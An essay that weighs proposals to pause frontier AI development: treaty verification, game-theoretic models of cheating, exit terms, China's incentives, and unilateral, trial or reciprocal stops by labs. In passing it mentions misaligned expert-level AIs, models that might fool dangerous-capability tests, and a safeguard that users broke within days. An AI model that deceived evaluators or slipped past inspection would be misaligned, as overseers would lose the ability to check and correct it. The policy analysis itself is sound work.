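In the timetable that Gan (2026) summarises in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and both sides make their research transparent.

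The pause comes so late because Plan A needs very capable AI to do the safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, described the steps in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Developers would first produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. They would then set vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, aiming to build systems that people can understand better or even prove safe. The 2040 restart assumes that this research succeeds. If nobody solves alignment, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely, although Semafor described the proposal as a temporary pause.

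Scher and colleagues have two objections to waiting. First, inspection becomes much harder once models can do AI research, because inspectors must check what the running copies are working on as well as what companies are training. Second, the first expert-level AIs may be unable to solve alignment quickly, or may be misaligned themselves, so people would be relying on safety research from systems they had no reason to trust. A supporter of Plan A can answer, as Amodei does about the 2023 letter, that weak models teach researchers too little. Plan A at least allows years for the automated research that labs hope to finish in months.

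### The argument for stopping together

The case for a treaty halt has three main premises:

1. Superintelligence built soon would probably be catastrophic.
2. A country that halts alone only hands the lead to a rival.
3. Countries can check whether the others comply.

Scher and colleagues believe the first premise but argue from a weaker one, that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%. These estimates are opinions about a technology nobody has built, but the people who gave them have little professional reason to exaggerate its dangers.

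A 10% risk may not justify a halt that lasts for decades, even if it is plainly too high to accept tomorrow. Suppose a 20-year halt would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. That is 0.4 percentage points for each year of delay, well inside the range of 0.1 to 1 that Carlsmith calculated. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should accept the halt, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today should probably reject it. If the halt cut the risk from 50% to 10%, the reduction would be 2 points a year and both should accept. How long a halt can be justified therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk.

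An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, because progress in most other fields would depend on the technology. The loss would be very large, as the comparison suggests, but the draft treaty would keep existing models running and allow specialised ones, so it is more like banning larger power stations than cutting off electricity. The essay adds that major technologies have always destroyed what people thought of as the world. Extinction would be different because nobody would survive it, as people did those earlier changes.

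Scher and colleagues support the second premise by estimating that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China that nobody enforced in other countries would last perhaps a couple of years before one of those countries reached the frontier.

Judging by Gan's model, the premise is too strong. When the leader halts, its rival loses a source of ideas to copy and slows down. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, and the leader can spend that year on safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do, so an agreement adds very little in the first year. With an agreement, however, both countries can keep pausing after that, and a joint pause of 36 months lowers the risk to 2.3%.

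These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves the risk at 94%, and even a joint 24-month pause leaves it at 79%, because the follower eventually builds its own dangerous system with less safety research behind it. Gan also starts from the AI Futures Project's assumption that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the model compares the options under stated assumptions but doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

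### What inspectors could and could not see

The third premise is strongest for large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Research is much easier to hide. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to come up with around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of their time. The draft treaty would leave a cluster twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

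Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help anyway. They include interviews with researchers, rewards for whistleblowers, sting operations, and AI tools that read a company's code and report only suspected violations. One of the most useful is to have inspectors review the code on every declared cluster. Many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big cluster to test its ideas, and the inspectors could then notice a method that nobody had approved.

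The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI, and guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort to 1–10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the four years a developer needs to get from 10^24 operations to 10^22 would become at least forty. A proportional slowdown is a generous assumption, because the few who continued might be the most capable or have government backing.

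It also assumes that people do the research. A project that used AI systems instead would need only chips and a suitable model. It could easily copy the systems rather than recruit researchers, and would have few employees who might become whistleblowers. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that this difficulty is already close.

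### Why a secret breakaway gets faster

Even good inspectors need time to find a secret project, and the other side needs time to respond. Gan asks how much time there would be if two countries paused and the follower secretly resumed. In the model, the follower advances each month by the sum of two amounts:

progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second amount is diffusion, the knowledge that spreads from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month (about 10.6% in the main example). As the follower approaches the halted leader, it has less left to copy, and its own slower research has to close the rest of the gap. If that research ran at a constant speed *a* and the gap at the start were *G*, catching up would take ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months. A six-month lead can therefore give the leader 12 months of safety.

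During a pause that both sides respect, the gap between leader and follower stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has the same gap to close as one that started on the first day, but four times the research capacity. Extra chips don't speed up diffusion, so its catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74, rather than by three quarters.

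Whether the agreement survives depends on what cheating is worth. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and complete strategic control at another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks away successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The results for each country are:

- both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
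- it cheats and nobody responds in time: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- it waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

A country that gets away with cheating gets 3.2, compared with about 2.5 if both countries cooperate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, unlike Carlsmith's stag hunt, so reassuring each country that the other will cooperate will not be enough. But if the other country detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.

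If a country cheats and inspectors find evidence of it *m* times a month on average, their chance of catching it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *mw* must be 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, which limits *m* to 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

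| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. At month 18.9, the catch-up time passes its critical value of 6.89 months.

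Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and how long the agreement holds depends heavily on them. It holds until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if monitoring costs twice as much. With a two-month delay between detecting a cheat and restarting, the agreement ends sooner, at month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement holds longer, until month 25.5.

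The direction of the result is more robust than the date, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow. The window would stop shrinking if the draft treaty's limit on yearly chip production kept each country's total computing power constant. Plan A would need a similar limit because its pause lasts 60 months. Its open research might also narrow the gap between the two countries, and Gan finds that a narrower gap leaves less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

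A more basic worry is that deterrence in this model requires catching only 32% of attempts to cheat, so a country that did cheat would succeed about two times in three. But Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to break away even once. To catch 95% of attempts within 12 months, each country in the example would have to spend about 6.7 on monitoring, more than four times what it gains from the agreement.

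Governments that were more afraid of a race would give up more to avoid one, but fear can also make it harder to deter cheating. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, including an 80% chance of catastrophe from racing, the leader would rather let a cheat win than restart the race, and the cheat knows this. The threat to restart the race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

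### How a halt would end

Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None defines the conditions under which its restrictions would have achieved their purpose and could end. Their terms mostly cover how a country may withdraw. An AI treaty also needs conditions for ending its restrictions, because most of its supporters want to build advanced AI eventually.

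The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have several years of success and agree on which methods work, misuse is under control, and a single globally supervised project can proceed carefully. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. If it then tries to build superintelligence, it can still be attacked.

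Finke recommends that the treaty last five years. A new organisation would use the time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and if the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could leave because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members should have time to respond if an outsider starts building one.

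The two proposals differ most in what happens if members can't agree. Under the draft, the halt continues, and because changing it requires consensus, either the United States or China could keep it in force forever. Under Finke's terms, the treaty expires unless its members extend it, so a single country that wanted to race might only have to wait five years. Companies that expected it to expire could spend those years preparing, and progress might then jump suddenly, as critics of a simple pause feared.

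A condition based on safety avoids a fixed date but is harder to judge. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the system was opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that made the first test its condition for restarting would have let development resume because of a safeguard that failed within a week. Companies would work hard to pass whatever test the treaty named. Opponents of a restart could also cheat, for example by causing incidents to show that AI was still dangerous.

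Barnett's 2023 warning that a pause could become permanent applies most strongly to the draft, which has no end date and allows a veto on ending it. However, arms treaties between great powers have often ended sooner than their supporters hoped. Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, in 2002. The ban on biological weapons has lasted since the 1970s without a withdrawal, but few governments saw much to gain from those weapons. The economic and military value of AI would give governments a strong reason to leave early, so a halt seems more likely to end prematurely than to become permanent.

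Katja Grace complains that people give up on slowing AI too easily, and her complaint also applies to people who give up on a halt because they fear it would be permanent. A halt could become permanent, but negotiators can reduce that risk by writing better exit terms. Finke notes that this drafting work has received little attention so far.

### Would China agree?

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. In October 2026 the American president publicly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The two governments have taken smaller steps, including a 2024 agreement to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Finke points out that many leading AI figures in both countries have signed a statement comparing the danger from AI to that of nuclear war, though they can't commit their governments.

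The pacing proposals give China little reason to join, because Amodei's export controls would hold Chinese labs back whether or not it joined. A country that expects to stay in second place also has less to lose by cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement lasts until month 18.9 if each country would get half the control in an open race. If the follower expects only 45%, it lasts until month 10.8, and at 40% it ends before month 3.

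The draft treaty offers China much more. China would have a veto on the council and inspectors inside American data centres. It could normally buy AI chips from other members, as long as inspectors could monitor the chips, but buying the machines that make them would still need the council's approval. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead in AI. The terms most likely to attract China are therefore the ones the United States would find hardest to accept. A weaker version that kept the export controls would win American support more easily but would be less likely to last.

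They suggest approaching the full treaty in stages. The two governments might begin by jointly promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems, and by starting to track chips. The governments would then set up secure channels between officials and produce yearly confidential reports on their most dangerous systems. The hotline for AI incidents that the White House has taken steps towards would fit this plan. These early steps would give the two sides some practice in checking each other's claims.

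### Building while the world waits for a treaty

A treaty becomes harder to verify the longer the labs continue without one. Each year of building adds chips that inspectors would later have to find, and brings the labs closer to models whose everyday use inspectors would have to monitor. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. This is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty but also wants the labs to continue until one exists.

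More capable AI may frighten governments into negotiating, and it could help inspectors by reviewing code that no human team would have time to read. But the alarm over the Hugging Face break-in has not yet produced the agreement that would justify the extra risk of more capable AI.

A lab that says it is waiting for a treaty could reduce the conflict without giving up much of its lead. It could publish the location and size of its clusters, pay for research on verification, and let inspectors practise on its own training runs. Scher judges that several of the most useful tools, especially those for checking how chips are used, still need a lot of development. A lab that declined to help build them would struggle to show that it wanted the treaty.

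## When one company stops: alone, on trial, or only if rivals do

A lab's leaders can halt its training runs whenever they choose, without a treaty. People who urge them to do so may mean any of three things.

In an unconditional unilateral stop, the company stays stopped until it believes it can continue safely, whatever its rivals do. In a trial stop, it stops first and invites others to join, but starts again if nobody does. Under a reciprocal pledge, it carries on for now but promises to stop if its rivals do.

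Critics often answer one of these proposals with an objection to another. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Scott Alexander, mocks this habit. The supporter proposes that the United States and China both pause training, and the opponent keeps complaining that China will race ahead while America pauses. In October 2026, Alexander published a long argument against unilateral stops, and one critic accused him of attacking an easily defeated version.

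### What lab leaders have said

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, saying "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

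Neither man made a pledge. Amodei only stated a preference in January, and a chief executive can advocate a pause while the company keeps training. His rejection of a pause in November may be consistent with that preference, since he was worried about authoritarian states at the time, but nobody could hold Anthropic to it.

The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, says both Altman and Hassabis have promised to stop if others do, but doesn't say when Altman made the promise. The protest group Stop The AI Race points instead to OpenAI's charter, which it says commits the company to stop competing if another lab is closer to artificial general intelligence. But the charter's clause applies only if the other project is safety-conscious and shares OpenAI's values, and it commits OpenAI to help that project finish,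 so one developer would still be building.

Stop The AI Race wants each lab's chief executive to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. It made this the main demand of a protest at Google DeepMind in September 2025, and took it to the other large labs in San Francisco in 2026. Sloan, in *Stop AI march*, wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but admired a protest whose demand the companies could conceivably meet.

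By July the organisers had added China to the condition. This makes the pledge easier for a chief executive to sign, because it removes the most common objection, but it also makes the pledge less likely to take effect. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at a march on 11 July.

Even if every lab promised to stop if the others did, they could all keep going without breaking their promises, because nobody's condition would have been met. To turn the pledges into a pause, the companies would need a common starting date, a shared definition of what must stop, and some way of checking that each had stopped.

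*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by GovAI, avoids the problem of who goes first by tying the pause to a failed test. Under its plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. This combines a threshold pause with a reciprocal pledge, but it still depends on tests that a model can't fool, which are difficult to design.

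A bare pledge could still be politically useful. If officials knew that every large American lab had publicly agreed to a mutual pause, they would find it harder to believe that the industry would fight one. A lab would also lose almost nothing by making the pledge, so most chief executives' reluctance to give a plain answer is somewhat informative.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander's post, *Against SURA*, gave its target a name: "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He applies the label to people who want to stop and have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. He calls a person, company or country "alignment-pilled" if it is convinced that alignment is a serious problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the three planks that Alexander attributes to SURA's supporters:

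1. An alignment-pilled company is morally obliged to stop, even if it expects the others to race on without it.
2. Alignment-pilled employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors.
3. An alignment-pilled country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects countries such as China to continue.

Someone could accept these as moral duties and still doubt that they would reduce the danger. Alexander's strategic argument is about the danger.

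He sorts the available plans into two broad classes. Plan A covers every plan that works towards a global pause, so it is broader than the AI Futures Project's plan of the same name. Plan C covers everything else, and Alexander's version of it is a form of spending the lead. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, breaks it into steps before criticising it:

1. The alignment-pilled companies race, and widen their lead over the rest as much as they can.
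2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander prefers Plan A and thinks people should try for it. But he expects it to fail, and believes that in a large share of the futures where humanity survives, somebody carries out Plan C well. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify an agreement, whereas Plan C needs the leading companies to care about alignment and to employ people who know how to work on it. If those companies stop and those employees leave, Plan C loses both. Mowshowitz summarises Alexander as saying that SURA even hurts Plan A.

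Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, after which humanity has a 90% chance of survival. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 50% if a careful company leads and 30% if none does. The overall chance of survival is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58%. If the careful companies stop for good and their example raises the chance of a global pause to 30%, the chance of survival falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 48%. Their example would have to raise the chance of a global pause to about 47% to keep the chance of survival at 58%.

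The result changes a lot if having a careful leader makes little difference to survival. If the chance of survival without a global pause falls only from 50% to 48% when the careful companies stop, they break even once the chance of a pause reaches 24%. Alexander's case therefore depends on careful companies being a good deal safer than the ones that would replace them.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason to think they are. Monitoring and delays are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead over its followers and some power over prices. If the leaders paused, the followers would catch up, and companies in a closer race would take more risks. He also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, the leaders have less to gain from stopping now, but they would also have time to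 rebuild a lead before they needed it. Decker's post is sponsored by Mechanize, an AI company, which he says does not affect his views.

### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may well fail and that the world should prepare for this, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he disagrees about what this means for any particular person or group, because the world can pursue both plans without everyone working on both. If thousands of people are already helping the labs prepare for Plan C, an activist who only demands a stop may be doing work that too few others do.

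Mowshowitz also distinguishes between everybody obeying SURA and a little more pressure to obey it. If every careful company closed tomorrow, Plan C would suffer badly. But another speech or resignation will not close Anthropic, and he thinks reasonable versions of the demand probably help Plan C too, although he is unsure. For example, a lab under public pressure to stop might find it easier to justify spending more on safety, or to pause when the time comes.

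According to Alexander, SURA makes sense only if you hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C, that racing is evil in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that quitting helps bring about a pause. Mowshowitz answers that the list is incomplete, so SURA could be right even if all four were false. He is very uncertain about the first belief. He thinks alignment under Plan C might be almost hopeless or might be difficult but achievable, and he respects people who have concluded that it is hopeless.

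That uncertainty should make both sides less confident. In the invented example above, if the chance of survival without a global pause were 5% no matter who led, any increase in the chance of a pause would justify stopping. Someone who takes that case seriously should be much more willing to stop than Alexander is, but should still consider the cases where a careful leader matters.

### Irving's trial stop

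The safety researcher Irving (2026) proposed the most developed alternative in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. He thinks Alexander refuted only a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped work on capabilities. It may stop only its frontier training runs, or also the smaller experiments meant to make future models more capable. If other labs do not pause in response, it resumes training.

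A company that pauses alone can write its own definition of the pause, based on its existing teams and projects, which causes less disruption elsewhere in the company. Labs that negotiate a joint pause must agree on what counts as frontier research, although each organises its work differently. The company pausing alone would also say that it wants to work with other companies and countries to strengthen its definition and gradually make its pause compatible with theirs.

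Irving would move staff from capabilities research to alignment and products, so the company would keep its experts and keep earning money from its existing models. This answers much of Alexander's objection, because a lab that resumed after a failed trial would still have its researchers and most of its position. It could then try to use its lead as Alexander wants.

Alexander defined SURA as having no plan for what to do if the race continues. Irving's proposal includes such a plan, a promise to resume, so it falls outside the definition. Irving points out that Alexander admits deep in his post that stronger versions exist. The dispute is partly about how many of the people who call for unilateral stops mean a stop with no option to resume.

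Lifland proposes a trial stop for a whole country, in which the United States would pause but resume if talks with China failed. This plan differs from Alexander's third plank for the same reason that Irving's plan differs from Alexander's first plank.

Irving would let a company define its own pause, so it could choose to pause only work it was going to postpone anyway. A trial stop limited to frontier training runs might gain as little time as Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. It could still persuade others to stop, but rivals would have less reason to see it as a sacrifice.

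### Why a conditional promise may be harder to get

Alexander reasons that a company would find it easier to promise to stop if its rivals stop than to stop by itself, because the promise commits it to less. He is right about preferences, since anyone willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop with others. Irving disagrees about how companies behave. To keep a conditional promise, managers must decide whether their rivals have really stopped, and what those rivals will do next if their own company stops. The evidence will be ambiguous, and Irving thinks companies do not usually act on ambiguous evidence.

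Suppose Anthropic has promised to stop if every major lab credibly does the same. OpenAI then cancels its largest training run but keeps improving its algorithms, while Google says it has paused but won't let anyone check. Anthropic's lawyers, researchers and investors could argue for months about whether the condition had been met, and the company would keep training in the meantime. If Anthropic had announced an unconditional stop, its managers would only need to know what their own teams were doing.

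A trial stop does not fully escape this problem, because the company must still judge at the end whether others have followed. But by then it has stopped, and everyone has had some time to respond. The danger is that its managers, falling further behind each week, will read unclear signs as proof that nobody is following. A company could reduce this temptation by announcing in advance which rivals must respond, by what date, and who will decide whether they have.

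### A three-month trial

The June LessWrong post proposed such a stop for Anthropic before Alexander wrote his post. Anthropic would halt capabilities work for three months, put all its resources into safety, and offer outsiders ways to verify this. It would announce that there was now a significant risk of accidentally creating an uncontrollable AI, and ask the other labs to join. The post predicts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would face enormous pressure to follow. It predicts that Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs would face less pressure, but would be unlikely to catch up in three months.

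The main evidence for this prediction is the reaction to Anthropic's decision to hold back its model Mythos. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute, which the post's writer had thought unlikely. The writer attributes this response more to Anthropic's restraint than to the model's hacking abilities. That is hard to establish, since a cybersecurity official had reason to worry about the abilities themselves. A new institute is also much less than a pause, and creating one is a government's decision rather than a competitor's.

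One commenter called the proposed stop a "one-time-only irreversible move" that was very unlikely to lead to a global pause. If Anthropic tried it and nobody followed, the next appeal might attract less attention. Another doubted that Anthropic's revenue would survive a stop, even though the company's quarrel with the Pentagon had not hurt revenue.

Restarting after a pause could be difficult if investors lose interest. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that fast progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, and that a pause would probably end that enthusiasm and bring on an "AI winter", a long period of low investment. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this kind of fear strange. She compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are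 unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as they expect.

Both have a pause of the whole industry in mind. If only Anthropic stopped, investors could move their money to OpenAI instead of abandoning AI. That makes a collapse of the field less likely but increases the risk to Anthropic, especially if it needed new money during the trial. Anthropic would still have products to sell, which is why Irving's plan to move staff to them matters.

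### How likely must others be to follow?

A simple calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how much the ability to resume is worth. Let *q* be the chance that rivals follow, *G* the gain if they do, and *C* the cost if they do not, all compared with carrying on. Stopping pays on average if

*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

which is the same as *q* > *C*/(*G* + *C*). Suppose the gain is 10 and the cost of an unconditional stop that nobody follows is 5. Then *q* must exceed 5/15, or one third. If a trial stop reduces the cost to 1, because the company resumes after losing only a few months, *q* need only exceed 1/11, or about 9%.

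A rival might be less willing to follow a company that has announced it may resume, but a trial stop can be worth more than an unconditional one even with a lower chance of success. If an unconditional stop had a 40% chance of success, it would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5, or 1. A trial stop is worth more than that if its chance of success is above 2/11, or about 18%. It would therefore be the better choice even if the prospect of resuming halved the chance that others followed, to 20%.

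Stopping on trial rather than unconditionally might not reduce the chance that rivals join. A rival that ignores an unconditional stop can keep racing without that competitor, but if the stop is only a trial, the competitor soon returns. The threat to resume gives a rival a reason to join if it prefers a mutual pause to a race.

The formula assumes that either all rivals follow or none do, although OpenAI might pause while xAI did not. It ignores laws that a stop might inspire even if no company followed. It also counts only what happens this time. The loss from a failed trial would be more than 1 if the trial discredited later appeals, and less than 1 if it taught a lab how to stop safely. The value of *q* should reflect only rivals that stop because of the company's example, not those that would have stopped anyway.

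Nobody knows the real values. OpenAI's halt in August 2026 is a poor test of *q* because the company stopped in response to security problems, not to invite a mutual pause.

### What would make a rival follow

Fudenberg and Koh studied this question with a model of two competing firms. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Development also risks a disaster that destroys both firms' profits, and the risk depends on the more advanced technology. The risk lasts only as long as either firm keeps developing. Once both stop, each keeps earning money from what it has already built.

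A firm in this model compares the percentage by which a little more development would raise its future profits with the chance that the development causes a disaster. If another month of work would raise all later profits by 3% and carries a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues. Once the monthly chance rises to 4%, it would rather stop, provided its rival's technology stays where it is.

At that point, a firm has a selfish reason to stop if its rival does, because it no longer needs to keep up and going on alone would risk more than it would gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm will go past this point if both see each other's decisions immediately and know that the other is rational. A careful company that stops could therefore lead its rival to stop too, even if the rival doesn't otherwise care about AI safety, so long as the rival believes in the danger to itself.

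The race might still go much too far, because each firm counts a disaster only as the loss of its own profits, and extinction is far worse than that. A lab head who thinks the risk is negligible would also stop much later, or never.

The result gets worse when firms learn of each other's decisions late, because each then wants to confirm that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the delay is long enough, both can keep waiting until disaster happens. If it is short enough, they do stop, and the upper limit on how far they overshoot on average is roughly proportional to the delay.

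The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may suspect that its rival is a reckless type that never stops. If suspicion is high, every outcome the model allows is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop immediately or race for ever, depending on what each expects the other to do. If suspicion is low enough, at least some coordination is certain, and two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

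Faster detection has a drawback at intermediate levels of trust. It lets a firm that has stopped prove it sooner, but it also means each firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore keep two firms from stopping at once when they otherwise would have, while a larger improvement can restore cooperation by making it safe to stop first.

A lab considering a trial stop therefore has some control over *q*, because it can let embedded evaluators confirm publicly that the training runs have ended, which would shorten the delay. But firms in the model can never restart, so the model describes an unconditional stop better than it describes Irving's. A rival might not treat a lab as having stopped if the lab has said it could resume in three months.

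### Would someone less careful take over?

The fear that a worse developer will take over concerns different rivals depending on who stops. If Anthropic alone stops, OpenAI and Google are best placed to benefit, not Chinese labs. The fear about China becomes relevant if the whole United States stops.

Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that American labs could slow down for a month without losing their lead over China, so the first stage of a slowdown would need an agreement only between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reply gives evidence of a six-month lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, scored 162 on the research group Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The first American model to beat that score, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out on 23 April.

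On that measure, a three-month stop by every American lab would use up about half the lead, or somewhat less on Gan's model. The index compares released models, so it could miss a larger gap between unreleased ones. It seems American labs could stop for a short trial and still be ahead, but the figures don't support a year-long American stop without an agreement.

American labs don't divide as clearly into careful and careless companies as Alexander suggests. Anthropic gives its evaluators wider access, but OpenAI has retained a broader promise to halt development. If the next company is nearly as careful as the one that stops, the loss *C* is small. The argument is stronger if the next company does much less testing.

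How much it matters which company leads also depends on how hard alignment is. A commenter on the June post argued that if a smart enough AI can solve alignment, any leading company will use it to do so, because no company wants to lose control of its own system. If the problem is extremely hard, the commenter argued, Anthropic will fail like everyone else. A careful leader makes the most difference between these extremes, where a few extra months of work or a willingness to delay a release would decide the outcome. The commenter's first claim is a little too optimistic, since a reckless company might release its model before it had solved alignment, but the second is sound.

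Vitalik objects that any group convinced of its own virtue can use the argument. He compares Alexander's plan with that of technology leaders who openly want America to dominate, and finds much the same reasoning in both, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. If every lab that thinks it is the careful one accelerates, the race gets faster and each lab's reason for joining it looks stronger.

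*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes Alexander's reply. He repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most convinced that alignment matters. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He compares this to nuclear weapons, where he would like a treaty abolishing them but would not want one country to give up all of its own while its enemies kept theirs.

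Ben Pace answers with a different nuclear story, in which firing more than 100 warheads would cause human extinction. Badistan is secretly building enough to threaten everyone and seize power, and Thirdistan starts building its own so that it can seize power first and then disarm Badistan. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped Badistan should reward or punish Thirdistan.

The two analogies differ in how much the owner's intentions control the danger. A country can keep a nuclear weapon for decades without using it, so it matters a great deal who has it. A misaligned superintelligence might cause a catastrophe against its builder's wishes. Keeping careful developers in the race protects people only to the extent that those developers can prevent such a catastrophe, and Alexander's comparison is fair only to that extent.

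### Would a careful lab stop at the brink?

Alexander's fallback works only if the careful companies stop near the danger point. Some evidence now suggests that labs can stop for a while. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reported OpenAI's August halt, and Anthropic put off its next pretraining run in November. A few years earlier, a sceptic could have said that no leading lab would delay a major model for safety.

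But those stops lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work. To use up its lead, a lab would have to stop for most of the time its rivals needed to catch up, even though it had a model that could enormously speed up its own research. Alexander's plan must also work in a tight race with a careless rival. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay do not cover that case, so the company would have to stop without having promised to.

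Waiting until the last moment also leaves little room for mistakes. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, points out that each new model speeds up work on the next, so developers will cover the last fifth of the distance to dangerous capabilities faster than the fifth before it. If the last fifth took four months and the one before it took eight, a developer who ignored a pause at 60% of the way would have twelve months of work left, but one who ignored a pause at 80% would have only four. A lab that slightly misjudged its own position could pass the danger point before it stopped.

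The careful companies would also need to agree on the pause with one another. Each might suspect the others of still training in secret, and each would prefer that the others stop first. Alexander doubts a global pause because of the same problem, though it should be easier to solve among two or three American companies than between governments. He accepts that the companies might fail.

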